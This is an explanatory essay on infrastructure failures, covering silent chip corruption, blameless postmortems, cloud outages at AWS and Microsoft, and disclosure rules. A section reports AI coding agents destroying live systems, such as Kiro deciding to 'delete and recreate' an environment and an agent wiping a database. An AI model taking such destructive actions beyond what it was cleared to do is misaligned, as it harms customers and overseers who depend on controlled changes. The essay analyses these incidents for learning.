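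Gunawi and colleagues discuss turning slow failures into complete ones as one remedy, because operators have good procedures for replacing a dead machine. One institution set a program to shut down any machine whose temperature or voltage came close to its limits. But a mistaken rule would shut down healthy machines, and in one deployment, removing machines that ran 10–20% slow could have led to data loss.

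### Wrong answers from working chips

Hardware can also run at full speed and produce wrong results. Engineers call this silent data corruption when nothing records an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how files went missing from a database at Facebook. A program calculated each file's size before decompressing it, and skipped the file if the size was zero. On one machine, the calculation sometimes returned zero for files that weren't empty, so the program skipped them without reporting an error. The loss became apparent only when other software couldn't find the files.

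The engineers switched on logging at every step on every machine involved, which led them to one computer. Its own health records showed no problems. After more tests, they found that one of its processor cores, core 59, always gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it got 1.1⁵² right. To find the faulty instruction, the engineers cut 430,000 lines of low-level code down to the 60 that reproduced the error.

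Once they had isolated the error, they could look for it elsewhere. Facebook ran calculations with known answers on hundreds of thousands of machines and, over about 18 months, found hundreds of defective processors, very roughly one for every thousand machines. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few defective cores per several thousand machines at Google and calls them "mercurial". A company with ten computers would probably never have such a core, and if it did, it might blame its software.

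Facebook looked for corruptions by running some tests on machines that were out of service for maintenance, and shorter ones alongside the machines' normal work. Meta (2022), Facebook's parent company, recommended using both. According to The Cyber Post, the shorter tests found 70% of the corruptions within 15 days, while the maintenance tests took six months to find those and the rest. The 70% figure leaves out any defect that neither kind of test exposed.

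Meta (2025) reports a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, and its full maintenance tests now cover every machine in 45 to 60 days. It also uses a method called Hardware Sentinel, which looks for cores where programs fail in unusual ways and needs no test calculations. Meta says this method outperforms its tests by 41%, but doesn't give the measure. Machines need repeated checks because a chip can pass for months and then wear out.

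Known-answer tests miss errors that appear only with particular data, and engineers can find some of these by comparing results from different cores. *SiliFuzz* (2021) describes a Google system that generates test programs, runs them on cores in many machines and checks whether the results differ. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built Orthrus, which repeats selected calculations on a different core while a program runs and adds 2–6% overhead. In tests with errors the researchers had planted, it caught 87% with one core set aside for checking and 96% with four. Real defects may behave differently.

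Training large AI models has made the problem more expensive, because thousands of chips work on one calculation and share their results. Meta warns that corrupted values can make training appear to progress when the model isn't improving, and that the effect may take weeks or months to show. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta report that hardware failed every 2.78 hours in training runs on 16,000 chips, and that silent corruption caused 1.4% of the failures. That would be about one case every eight days.

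Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective chips at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Standard stress tests there miss more than 60% of such chips. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before the chips entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. In one case, engineers started the same training run ten times from the same saved point. The model's error measure jumped in some runs but not others, and the jumps came at different steps. A software bug would normally cause a jump at the same step every time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. Engineers who suspect their code first can spend days or weeks looking for a nonexistent bug.

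ByteDance finds defective chips by dividing the cluster into two halves and giving both the same data. It first removes every source of randomness, so that healthy chips must produce results identical to the last digit. Where the halves differ, engineers repeat the step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and look for the first result that doesn't match. Zheng and colleagues say this has resolved 40 incidents and cut diagnosis from days to under an hour. The tests have to use the data from the original failure, because the defects appear only with certain data. When engineers replayed that work, the worst chips got it wrong every time, and the most elusive about once in a hundred million attempts.

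Comparing identical machines doesn't reveal a mistake they all make. *SiliFuzz* distinguishes electrical defects, which affect one or a few chips, from logic bugs, which are part of a chip's design and so affect every copy. To find a logic bug, engineers need a chip of another design or a known correct answer. Likewise, if the insurer's program wrongly refuses a claim because of how it weighs the evidence, it will refuse the claim again on a second server. Only a different program or a person who knows the policy could catch the error.

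## Blameless postmortems: contents, reasoning and results

The engineer who traces a failure to its cause may be the only person who understands it. Operators write postmortems to share that knowledge with colleagues and sometimes customers. At Google, teams set triggers for a postmortem in advance, such as lost data or a slow repair, and anyone with a stake in the service can also request one. Etsy has a broader criterion and, according to its *Blameless problem solving*, holds a review after an event whose outcome surprised the company.

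The insurer's slowly worsening claims program would probably have set off none of those triggers. Nobody had measured its error rate, so nobody was surprised by it. A review would most likely start with a request from someone who saw the effects, such as an appeals clerk who notices customers winning more often.

### One postmortem, part by part

Google's *Example Postmortem* covers a 66-minute failure of a search engine for Shakespeare's works. Google evidently invented the incident, in which someone finds a lost sonnet in the glove compartment of a DeLorean, but the document follows the company's own template.

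It opens with the date, the authors and a one-sentence summary, and gives the impact as an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue. The amount of error budget the outage used depends on whether the team counts minutes or failed searches. With a 99.9% target over 30 days, 66 minutes of total failure would use about one and a half months of budget. But traffic had risen to 88 times its usual level, so counting failed searches against the budget for a normal month would bring the total to about 134 months.

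The next part separates causes from the trigger. Whenever someone searched for a word that wasn't in Shakespeare's known works, the software failed to release a file descriptor, one of a limited number of handles that a program uses to open files and connections. Such searches were normally so rare that nobody noticed the leak. The sonnet contained a new word, and thousands of people searched for it at once. Servers ran out of descriptors and crashed, which pushed more load onto the others. The leak and the load were the causes, and the rush of visitors was the trigger. The distinction is useful because the team can repair a leak but can't prevent a surge of interest in a sonnet.

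A timeline gives the events minute by minute. The outage began at 14:54 and monitoring paged an engineer at 14:55. He declared an incident at 15:01 and chose a colleague to coordinate the response. At 15:18 a developer found the leak. The engineers then directed all traffic to one cluster of servers, which they let fail, while they enlarged the others to ten times their original size. By 15:36 they had the worst under control. They moved traffic back in steps, starting with 1%, and the outage ended at 16:00. Most entries name somebody, but there is no name in the 15:34 entry, which records that the team found its estimate of how many extra servers it needed was wrong by about a factor of ten.

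The postmortem also lists what went well, what went wrong and where the team got lucky. One piece of luck was that an email about the sonnet was at the top of an engineer's inbox when he needed the text. Recording this keeps readers from crediting the whole recovery to good procedure. The action plan has nine items, each with an owner and a type, such as preventing a recurrence or limiting the damage. The team had finished three. Because the error budget is gone, one of the other six is to stop releases for a month or seek an exception.

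Senior engineers at Google check a draft for completeness before the team shares it more widely. Google holds that an unreviewed postmortem "might as well never have existed".

Someone filling in this template for the insurer's claims program would have trouble with almost every part. They couldn't give a start time or a trigger. They could estimate the impact only after independent reviewers had rechecked a sample of claims, and the timeline would be mostly months in which nobody noticed a problem.

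### Punishment and silence

The entry about the miscalculation exists only because somebody was willing to admit to it. In a 2012 Etsy essay, republished on Kitchen Soap, John Allspaw explained why people often aren't willing. An engineer does something that contributes to an outage, and the company punishes, shames or retrains them. Engineers come to trust their managers less, so after the next outage they protect themselves by leaving out details. Managers then know less about how people actually do the work, and other engineers don't hear about faults that could cause later outages. Errors become more likely, and the cycle starts again.

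Allspaw rejects the view that a system is safe apart from a few unreliable people, which he calls the "Bad Apple Theory", a name he took from Sidney Dekker. The idea of a latent fault comes from the psychologist James Reason, who pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes in the slices line up, and most of the holes exist long before the action that triggers the accident.

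Allspaw bases his case against deterrence on a remark by Erik Hollnagel, who held that people cause accidents because they believe one of three things: that the accident can't happen, that it has nothing to do with what they are doing, or that the likely benefit is well worth the risk. In the first two cases, people don't see the accident coming, so fear of punishment can't prevent it and only makes them keep quiet. In the third, people knowingly take a risk and might take less of it if they expected to be punished, so Hollnagel's remark doesn't rule out punishment altogether.

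Allspaw's answer is a "just culture", which tries to balance safety with accountability. Engineers give a full account of what they did, saw and expected, without fear of punishment, and then help design the repairs. Allspaw admits that people have to judge whether some actions were acceptable, and he wants the engineers who do the work to say what counts as acceptable, since managers often misunderstand the work.

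Etsy gives an example from its own reviews. An engineer named Phil caused a nine-minute outage and told the meeting that he hadn't been paying attention. The group was ready to conclude "engineer error", but the facilitator asked him to go through what he had done that day. Phil had asked two colleagues to check his change, waited for the automatic tests, and read the results page as showing no failures. A colleague pointed out that the page on the screen showed eight. The font put slashes through its zeros and slanted its digits, so an 8 looked much like a 0, and most people in the room had misread it too. If the meeting had accepted Phil's explanation, the next engineer would have used the same hard-to-read page.

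Google also rewards candour. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. He received two bonuses from colleagues and applause from an audience of thousands. That probably encourages candour more than a policy document does, though he had also handled the incident well. Applauding someone who took an hour to notice the outage would be a harder test of blamelessness.

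### Choosing a cause

Allspaw calls the urge to find a "root" cause seductive because it lets people feel they have understood an event and can start fixing things. He quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who thinks that "the whole concept of 'root cause' needs to be reconsidered".

The Shakespeare outage shows the difficulty of choosing a root cause, because the choice also determines who has to change. The software leaked descriptors, the index lacked the new sonnet, the servers had no way to turn away excess traffic, and the team was out of practice with failures of this kind. If the leak is the root cause, the developers have to fix it. If it is the missing overload protection, the operators may have to add it. If it is the lack of practice, the team's managers have to find time for drills.

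An investigation has to stop somewhere, and a sensible place is at a cause that somebody can remove. Google's example postmortem handles this well enough by naming two causes and proposing repairs for several more. The choice of where to stop does more harm when a company counts its outages by cause, because the company then puts each outage into one category.

Google's example recommends finding causes with the "5 Whys", a method from Toyota. Why did searches fail? The servers crashed. Why did they crash? They ran out of descriptors. Why did they run out? The software lost one whenever someone searched for an unknown word. Why was the word unknown? The index didn't include the sonnet. Why not? The indexing program apparently didn't run continuously. These questions lead to faster indexing as a fix and leave out overload. If the second answer had been that each crash pushed traffic onto the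 remaining servers, the same method would have led to overload as a cause and missed the index.

A team can avoid this by asking for more than one answer to each question. But two answers to each of five questions give 32 end points, so somebody still has to decide which to pursue.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was, also affects what people write. CodeAhoy's *Blameless Postmortems* (2016) gives "How could they not have noticed?" as a typical question from someone with this bias. The bias also distorts timelines. The Shakespeare timeline includes the lucky email because it turned out to matter. The engineer presumably had plenty of other messages that afternoon, but the reader doesn't have to pick the useful one out of them.

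Facilitators can reduce the bias by having people describe what they saw before the group decides what mattered, as happened with Phil. Telemetry also helps because machines record it before anyone knows the outcome, but Etsy's servers did not record what the 8 looked like to Phil. Allspaw expects the bias to persist whatever reviewers do.

Hindsight is more misleading when the decline is slow. An investigator who knows how high the insurer's error rate eventually rose will see a warning in every monthly figure, though at the time nobody could have told most of the monthly changes from chance.

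### Repairs that nobody makes

Google describes a real outage that began while engineers were doing the routine job of retiring one rack of servers. The program that erased the rack's disks finished, but a later step failed, so the engineers ran the whole process again to find the fault. The program requested a list of machines still in use in that rack and got an empty list, because their disks had already been erased. A bug made it treat the empty list as no filter at all, and within minutes it had erased the disks of all of Google's machines of that type worldwide. Google's main data centres took over the traffic, so few users noticed, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

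Three years later, a similar incident took some of the same kind of machines out of service. Google says the repairs from the first postmortem had greatly reduced the damage. It acknowledges that this doesn't always happen, and that teams often forget repairs when they have no formal system for tracking them. If a company rewards people for writing postmortems but not for finishing the repairs, many repairs go unfinished. Google holds two "FixIt" weeks a year and gives small prizes to the engineers who complete the most repairs.

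Google also wrote a deliberately bad postmortem about the erased disks, as an example of what to avoid. It came out four months late, blamed individuals by name, and proposed to "make humans less error-prone", a repair that nobody could ever mark as done.

Google and Etsy disagree about the purpose of a review. Google considers a postmortem with no repairs ineffective. Etsy wants the meeting to be primarily for learning, and thinks that people who arrive looking for repairs tend to settle on the explanation they already had. Etsy's approach suits a failure that nobody understands yet, and Phil's case supports it. Google's approach has an advantage for people who weren't at the meeting, because they can check whether a team finished a repair but not whether it learned anything. Google also warns in its example that the first repairs people think of are often too drastic or too expensive.

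### Who escapes blame

Blameless reviews still need to establish what individuals did. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, a practitioner's account, gives the example of an engineer who bypassed three warnings before doing something destructive. The engineer may have shown poor judgement, but if every example in the documentation includes the option that turns the warnings off, the documentation is mostly at fault. An investigator can't tell these cases apart without asking exactly what the engineer did. Some teams refuse to ask because they think a blameless culture forbids it, and they end up with as little information as a company that punishes people.

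The same writer suggests that if one person keeps causing incidents, the problem is probably that person, but if many people make the same mistake, the problem is the system. This test has to account for how much work each person does, because an engineer who releases ten changes a week will cause more outages than an equally careful colleague who releases one. Google tells managers not to stigmatise people or teams that produce many postmortems.

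The more serious worry is that blamelessness also protects the people at the top. "The team lacked capacity for testing" is a blameless sentence, but it leaves out whoever cut the testing budget. In principle a blameless review should expose such decisions, because it looks for the organisational weaknesses behind an individual's error, but in practice the people who run the review work for the people who made the decisions. When a vice-president starts to assign blame, Google advises engineers to steer the conversation back to a constructive question, but this doesn't help when the executive's own decision was one of the causes.

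Blamelessness also protects only the organisation's own staff. Britain's Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches for shortfalls that the faulty Horizon accounting software had created, which shows how the Bad Apple Theory can harm people outside that protection. An insurer could run excellent blameless reviews for its engineers and still treat every customer who disputes a refusal as a likely cheat.

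### Does it work?

Google writes "with confidence" that its postmortem culture has given it fewer outages, but gives no figures. The two outages that erased or removed its machines come closer to evidence, because the second did less damage, but much else had changed at Google in the three years between them.

The number of postmortems is a poor measure of whether blameless review works. Suppose a team has 20 faults a year and engineers report half of them, so it writes 10 postmortems. If blameless review then works as Allspaw hopes, faults might fall to 15 and engineers might report 14 of them. The team would be safer, but its postmortem count would have risen by 40%. A fair test would need a count of failures that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report them, such as the share of failed requests, and a comparison with teams that didn't change their practice.

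Postmortems are more clearly useful as data. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* counts what triggered outages in a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New software releases triggered 37%, changes to settings 31%, changes in users' behaviour 9%, and hardware only 2%. Google can use such counts to decide where to focus its effort. For instance, they could justify work on safer releases, which no single postmortem could do.

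In Google's separate breakdown of root causes, software accounts for 41.35%, failures in the development process for 20.23% and the behaviour of complex systems for 16.90%. Human error isn't among the five largest categories. That may reflect blameless practice more than human reliability, because an engineer who looks for the conditions behind a mistake will classify it under those conditions.

Other analyses differ. *Incidents*, from another company, attributes about a third of the impact to changes, whereas 68% of outages at Google were attributed to them. *Reading postmortems* finds that faulty configuration is the most common cause of really bad outages. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first measures impact, the second counts outages, the third considers only the worst outages, and each uses its own categories. But nobody could use them to tell which company handles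 changes better.

Google's count also includes performance decay, at 5%, but only where it became bad enough for somebody to write a postmortem. A service that got worse for two years without crossing that threshold would not appear, so the table can't show how common slow degradation is.

### When an AI agent made the change

Allspaw's argument is about people who fear for their jobs, but AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, now make some of the changes that cause outages. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that one of them had caused an outage at AWS. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system in mid-December. Kiro's solution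 was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon confirmed a disruption but disputed the explanation. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the cause "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that an AI tool was involved only by coincidence. The newspaper also reported a second outage, but Amazon said the claim that this outage had affected AWS was entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

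Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check either account. But even if Amazon is right that the cause was "user error", Allspaw would have gone on to ask why the engineer had those permissions and why the agent could use all of them. The newspaper reports that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them. AWS normally requires a second person's approval, but it apparently did not apply that rule to an agent acting for the first person. Amazon responded by making peer review compulsory for access to live systems, which fits this explanation better than "user error". Amazon says it also reviewed the event under its two-decade-old process for learning from errors, and that internal review probably contains more detail than the public reply.

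The cause was in dispute again in March, after four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's retail site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document for a meeting about the incidents listed changes made with generative AI as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that case had followed bad advice that an agent "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassment, but the episode shows that a company can settle the cause of a failure before the review begins.

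That last explanation is much better than "user error" because it identifies something to repair. The wiki was out of date, the agent had no way to detect that, and the engineer trusted the agent. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar chain of events outside Amazon. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation couldn't distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove, and it destroyed the database. He recovered the data with help from AWS, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that should have stopped it. Google's disk-erasing program, which involved no AI, had failed in much the same way years earlier. In both cases the software no longer had a correct record of which machines existed, and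 nothing stopped it from deleting the wrong ones.

An agent won't leave things out for fear of losing its job, but the engineer who started it might. If the company blames an outage on "user error", the next engineer has a reason not to mention the agent, and managers will know less about how often agents cause trouble. Allspaw's cycle can therefore continue, with people also keeping quiet about agents.

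Investigators can also examine an agent in ways they couldn't examine Phil. Many agents keep a full record of their commands. An investigator who has saved the state of the system can run the same agent on the same task a hundred times and count how often it deletes the database, much as ByteDance uses replays to find faulty chips. If the agent deletes nothing in a hundred runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), which is a lot for a command that destroys a database. The investigator also needs the wiki as it was on the day of the incident, not the version that somebody has since corrected.

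The Bad Apple Theory is also less foolish when applied to an AI model than to a person, because correcting a model's tendency to delete things corrects every copy, while replacing one careless engineer does nothing about the others. The company should still fix the outdated wiki, because the next model would read it too.

### When an AI system writes the account

Microsoft studied how well a language model could write about its outages. *Assess and Summarize* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 6,000 outages across 18 of the company's cloud systems. Each outage set off about nine incident reports on average, which engineers had to read to write a summary. They typically finished about an hour after the outage began, but nearly a quarter of the summaries took more than twice that long.

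Microsoft's system, Oasis, groups related incident reports using rules written by engineers, records of past incidents and a trained model. Then a version of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 that Microsoft had trained further on this task writes the summary. Jin and colleagues had 54 people who had been in charge of outages rank summaries by the models and by the original engineers, and concluded that Oasis matched the engineers. It was also 251 times as fast as the median engineer, which works out to about 14 seconds. If that comparison uses the hour above, it overstates Oasis's advantage, because the hour began when customers first felt the outage and so includes the time engineers spent investigating.

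Today's models are much more capable than those, so the result is a poor guide to how well an AI system could write a postmortem now. The more lasting difficulty is that a model can summarise an incident without investigating it. Oasis worked from reports that monitors and engineers had already written. No such report would have mentioned the font on Etsy's test page, and a model summarising Phil's own account would have written that he hadn't been paying attention. Etsy warns that a review based on a single perspective creates only "an illusion of understanding", and a well-written summary can make that illusion more convincing.

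Microsoft's judges could also rely on their own knowledge because they had been in charge of the outages, whereas nobody is in charge of a slow decline while it is happening. If an AI system wrote the insurer's postmortem from the claims program's logs, it could accurately describe two years of prompt replies, and no one at the company would know enough to say what was missing.

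## Public disclosure: status pages, published reports and reporting laws

Most postmortems stay inside the company that wrote them, so outsiders have to rely on status pages and published reports. The operator writes both and usually decides whether to publish a report.

### Who changes a status page

A status page lists an operator's services, often by region, with a label beside each one such as "operational", "degraded" or "major outage". At large operators a person usually sets these labels, although they look automatic. Engineers first confirm that an alert is real and work out which services and regions are affected. Somebody then drafts a notice that should still be accurate an hour later, and in many companies a manager has to approve it. A burn-rate alert can reach an engineer within a minute of a total outage, but these steps can easily take half an hour.

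The company also chooses how bad a fault must be to appear on its status page. Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025), who collected years of failure data from status pages and users in *Cloud Uptime Archive*, see a reason to leave out small faults, since announcing thousands of them would tire customers and make the operator look less reliable than it is. Microsoft splits its notices between a public page and a portal for customers' administrators. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft 365 Down Again?*, a problem that affects a single organisation may appear in the portal before it reaches the public page, or may never reach the public page.

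An operator can also post about a failure before customers notice it. On 13 July 2020 GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, began investigating a failure at 4:06 UTC, early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States. Talluri and colleagues found no complaints at that hour. GitHub identified the cause at 5:53, and complaints increased as people started work.

The delay is worst when the status page depends on the service that has failed. On 28 February 2017, an AWS engineer was investigating a slow billing system for S3, a storage service that much of the web relies on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) says that at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time the engineer followed an established procedure but entered one input incorrectly, so a command meant to remove a few servers removed many. Two central parts of S3 then needed a full restart, which AWS hadn't done in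 its larger regions for many years, and S3 wasn't working normally again until 1:54 p.m. AWS says it couldn't update the status of individual services on its dashboard until 11:37 because the tool for doing so needed S3. In the meantime, it put a banner on the page and posted on Twitter. However, eWeek's *AWS Outage Shows Even the Most Reliable Cloud Platforms Crash* reports that the dashboard became accurate only once S3 was running again.

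AWS published its explanation two days after the 2017 outage. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) focused on the idea that a typo could bring down the internet. AWS instead emphasized that its tool had let one command remove too much capacity too quickly, and it added limits to the tool. It also made the tool for its status dashboard run in several regions.

That arrangement failed on 7 December 2021. Congestion on an internal network began at 7:30 a.m. and kept the dashboard's tools from switching properly to their standby region (AWS, 2021). AWS was updating the page by 8:22, 52 minutes into the event, but the congestion had also cut engineers off from their own monitoring data, so they had little to report at first. Customers couldn't open a support case for nearly seven hours. In October 2025 the support centre did switch regions as designed, but a program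 that looks up account details sent it invalid responses, and it locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Before each outage, AWS had fixed the dependency that caused the previous failure, but a different dependency then failed.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

The 2025 outage began with DNS, the system that turns names such as web addresses into the numeric addresses of machines. DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software keeps up to date. A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate locations so that the others can carry on if one fails. Each copy picks up the latest plan and applies it to one DNS name after another.

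By AWS's account, the failure needed an unlucky order of events:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, began to apply it, and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The faster Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
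4. Meanwhile the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the answer was out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every numeric address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared with it.

Engineers call this a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of two programs acts first. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to fix them manually.

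From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, all new connections to DynamoDB in Northern Virginia failed. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and had restored the records by 2:25. If nothing else had depended on DynamoDB, the outage would have ended at about 2:40, after less than three hours.

But EC2, which rents out virtual machines, did depend on DynamoDB. A management program holds a lease on each of AWS's physical servers and has to check in with the server every few minutes to keep it. The checks use DynamoDB, so the leases lapsed through the night. Virtual machines that were already running carried on, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and it queued them to try again. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers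 held back incoming work and began restarting the program's machines, and by 5:28 the program had a lease on every server.

That recovery set off the next failure. A backlog of network settings had built up, so new machines started without a working connection. Load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines, rely on a separate system that tests whether each machine is healthy. This system brought new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so some tests failed even though the equipment being tested was fine. It repeatedly removed healthy machines from service and restored them when the next test passed. This was the reverse of a gray failure, in which monitoring reports a failing system as healthy. Engineers learned of the problem at 6:52 and turned off the automatic removal at 9:36. They lifted the last limits on starting virtual machines at 1:50 p.m.,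 and AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20. Some customers of its Redshift database were affected until 4:05 the next morning.

heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that AWS gave a brief summary when service returned, and that the messaging app Signal had been down for hours. By 23 October, programmers were discussing the full account in a Hacker News thread, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in US-East-1 Region* (2025). AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can drop at once, add a test of the lease program's recovery, and control incoming work better when queues grow.

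An outsider can follow this account from a check that the software made too early to a phone app that stopped working. But AWS doesn't explain why the first Enactor was slow, say how many customers were affected or requests failed, or give dates for most of the repairs. AWS's statements also differ on when the outage ended. Converge Digest, which followed the status updates on the day, put the end at 3:01 p.m., 41 minutes later than the final account.

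### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

Microsoft's outage is the most instructive of 2026 for disclosure because the company took eight days to settle on an account of it. A second International Business Times article under the same headline dates Microsoft's first public word to shortly before 18:00 UTC on 12 November, more than an hour and a half after email failed. Microsoft's early explanation, quoted by International Business Times Australia, was a fault introduced during a network upgrade. On 16 November a Microsoft executive, Charles Lamanna, named the defective July fix. In a post quoted in ABC Audio's *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026), he said recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it returned. Waiting leases had overwhelmed AWS's program in much the same way. Early accounts attributed the missing server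 capacity to an unrelated issue, which Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, identifies as planned maintenance. Accounts of the outage's length also differ. The timeline in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) has Microsoft declaring the incident resolved at 04:15 on 14 November, about 12 hours after the end given in the preliminary report.

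### Operators' notices and users' complaints

Talluri and colleagues tested whether operators and users report the same failures. Because operators rarely publish a complete list of failures, the researchers treated the official notices as the truth and looked for matching complaints on Outage.Report, a site that works like Downdetector. GitHub announced five major failures in the period they examined, and users complained during four of them. AWS announced four, and users complained during two. Many of the minor failures that the companies announced drew no complaints.

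About two-thirds of the complaints about GitHub were that the website was down, whereas GitHub's minor notices covered matters like degraded performance or trouble copying a project. People are much less likely to report a service that has become slightly worse than one that stops them working, so crowd-sourced reports are a poor way to detect slow degradation. Nine major failures are also too few to say much about how reliable the notices are, and a comparison that treats the notices as the truth can't find failures that operators left out.

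In the bachelor's thesis *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures*, Cetin (2023) extracted 808 failures of three cloud providers from complaints on Downdetector between 2018 and 2020, and compared them with the failures on the providers' own status pages. Two of the archive's researchers supervised the thesis, which was written at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam.

| Provider | Failures found in users' complaints | Failures on the provider's status page |
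|---|---|---|
| AWS | 452 | 380 |
| Microsoft Azure | 314 | 211 |
| Google Cloud | 42 | 442 |

Google ranks as the most reliable of the three by its users' complaints but the least reliable by its own notices. It may have announced more of its failures than the other two did. It also had far fewer customers than AWS at the time, and the complaints about it begin only in November 2018. Only 12 of Google's failures matched by starting time.

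Cetin also found a possible omission. AWS's second-highest monthly average of complaints came in October 2019, but Cetin found no notice of an outage on its status page. Other sources reported an attack that flooded AWS with bogus traffic.

Cetin's count of 808 failures is less reliable than the October peak. Downdetector's page for an event covers 23 hours and 45 minutes, and Cetin counted a failure whenever complaints rose above their 75th percentile for that period. Complaints can exceed that level for only a quarter of the period, or about six hours, so the method could not find a longer failure, and the longest it found lasted six hours. A different threshold would have produced a different count. The October peak comes from the raw complaints, so it doesn't depend on the threshold, though complaints can also come from people whose own connection has broken.

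Operators often announce failures without explaining them. Talluri and colleagues found that 2.1% of AWS's notices in 2020 gave a cause, and that nearly 46% of the Azure and Google Cloud outages they classified by hand had no stated cause. Full reports are even rarer. AWS lists three post-event summaries for the years Cetin studied, when its status page recorded 380 failures. Some of the 380 overlap because AWS lists each affected service separately, but the great majority of its announced failures never got a public account like the one for October 2025.

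Public records of outages also disappear. AWS's dashboard shows only the past 12 months. Most of the data on complaint sites stays up for less than a day, and Downdetector blocked the archive from collecting it, so that part of the archive ends in December 2020.

Twitter removed its status page after Elon Musk took the company private in October 2022 and up to 75% of the staff lost their jobs. Talluri and colleagues used data from Outage.Report to check whether the service had become less reliable. They counted 23 failures in the year before the sale and 13 in the year after, and concluded that the job losses had done no significant harm to reliability. They checked that the number of users hadn't fallen as steeply as the number of failures. But complaints per failure also fell, from about 47 to about 15, so users may have become less inclined to complain. An official record of outages would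 have helped to settle the question.

### Why companies publish anything

One reason most operators keep a status page is that the public notices a large outage anyway. Downdetector had more than 100,000 reports of Microsoft's outage within an hour of the first announcement, and a company that stays silent leaves the explanation to others. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) notes that official statements that autumn regularly ruled out a cyberattack. Microsoft also ruled out AI agents.

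Contracts are another reason to disclose outages. Business customers can ask Microsoft for service credits when availability falls below the promised level, and they will want to know how long the outage lasted. Microsoft has a standing practice of reporting to them. In a notice about a 27-minute failure in April 2026, reproduced in the university Missouri S&T's *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026), it promised a preliminary report within two business days and a final one within five. Credits also give a company a reason to say an outage ended earlier than it did.

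Engineers also read these accounts closely, and many of them advise their employers on which service to buy. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, had an outage of just over six hours on 20 February 2026. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, apologised on the company's blog the same day and gave a detailed account. Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, a quarter of those it announces for them. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, explains that a clean-up job had treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. Google's disk-erasing program had treated an empty list the same way years before, and an engineer who knows about one failure can learn from the other. After AWS's report, InfoQ (2025) found engineers debating whether to spread their systems over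 several regions or leave the public cloud.

Publishing a report commits a company to less than it seems to. Microsoft's final report lists repairs but opens with a notice that the document "should not be interpreted to be a commitment on the part of Microsoft".

The insurer in the running example has none of these reasons to publish. The people it wrongly refuses don't know the refusal was wrong, their policies don't offer a credit for a bad decision, and nobody outside the company has the records needed to judge its account.

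### What the law requires

Governments can force companies to disclose outages when customers can't. Legislators have mostly done this for industries whose failures spread, such as finance and telecommunications, and the reports go to officials.

| Rule | Who reports | What they must report | First report due | Final report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | banks, insurers and other financial firms | major incidents involving their technology | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware of it | a month after an intermediate report |
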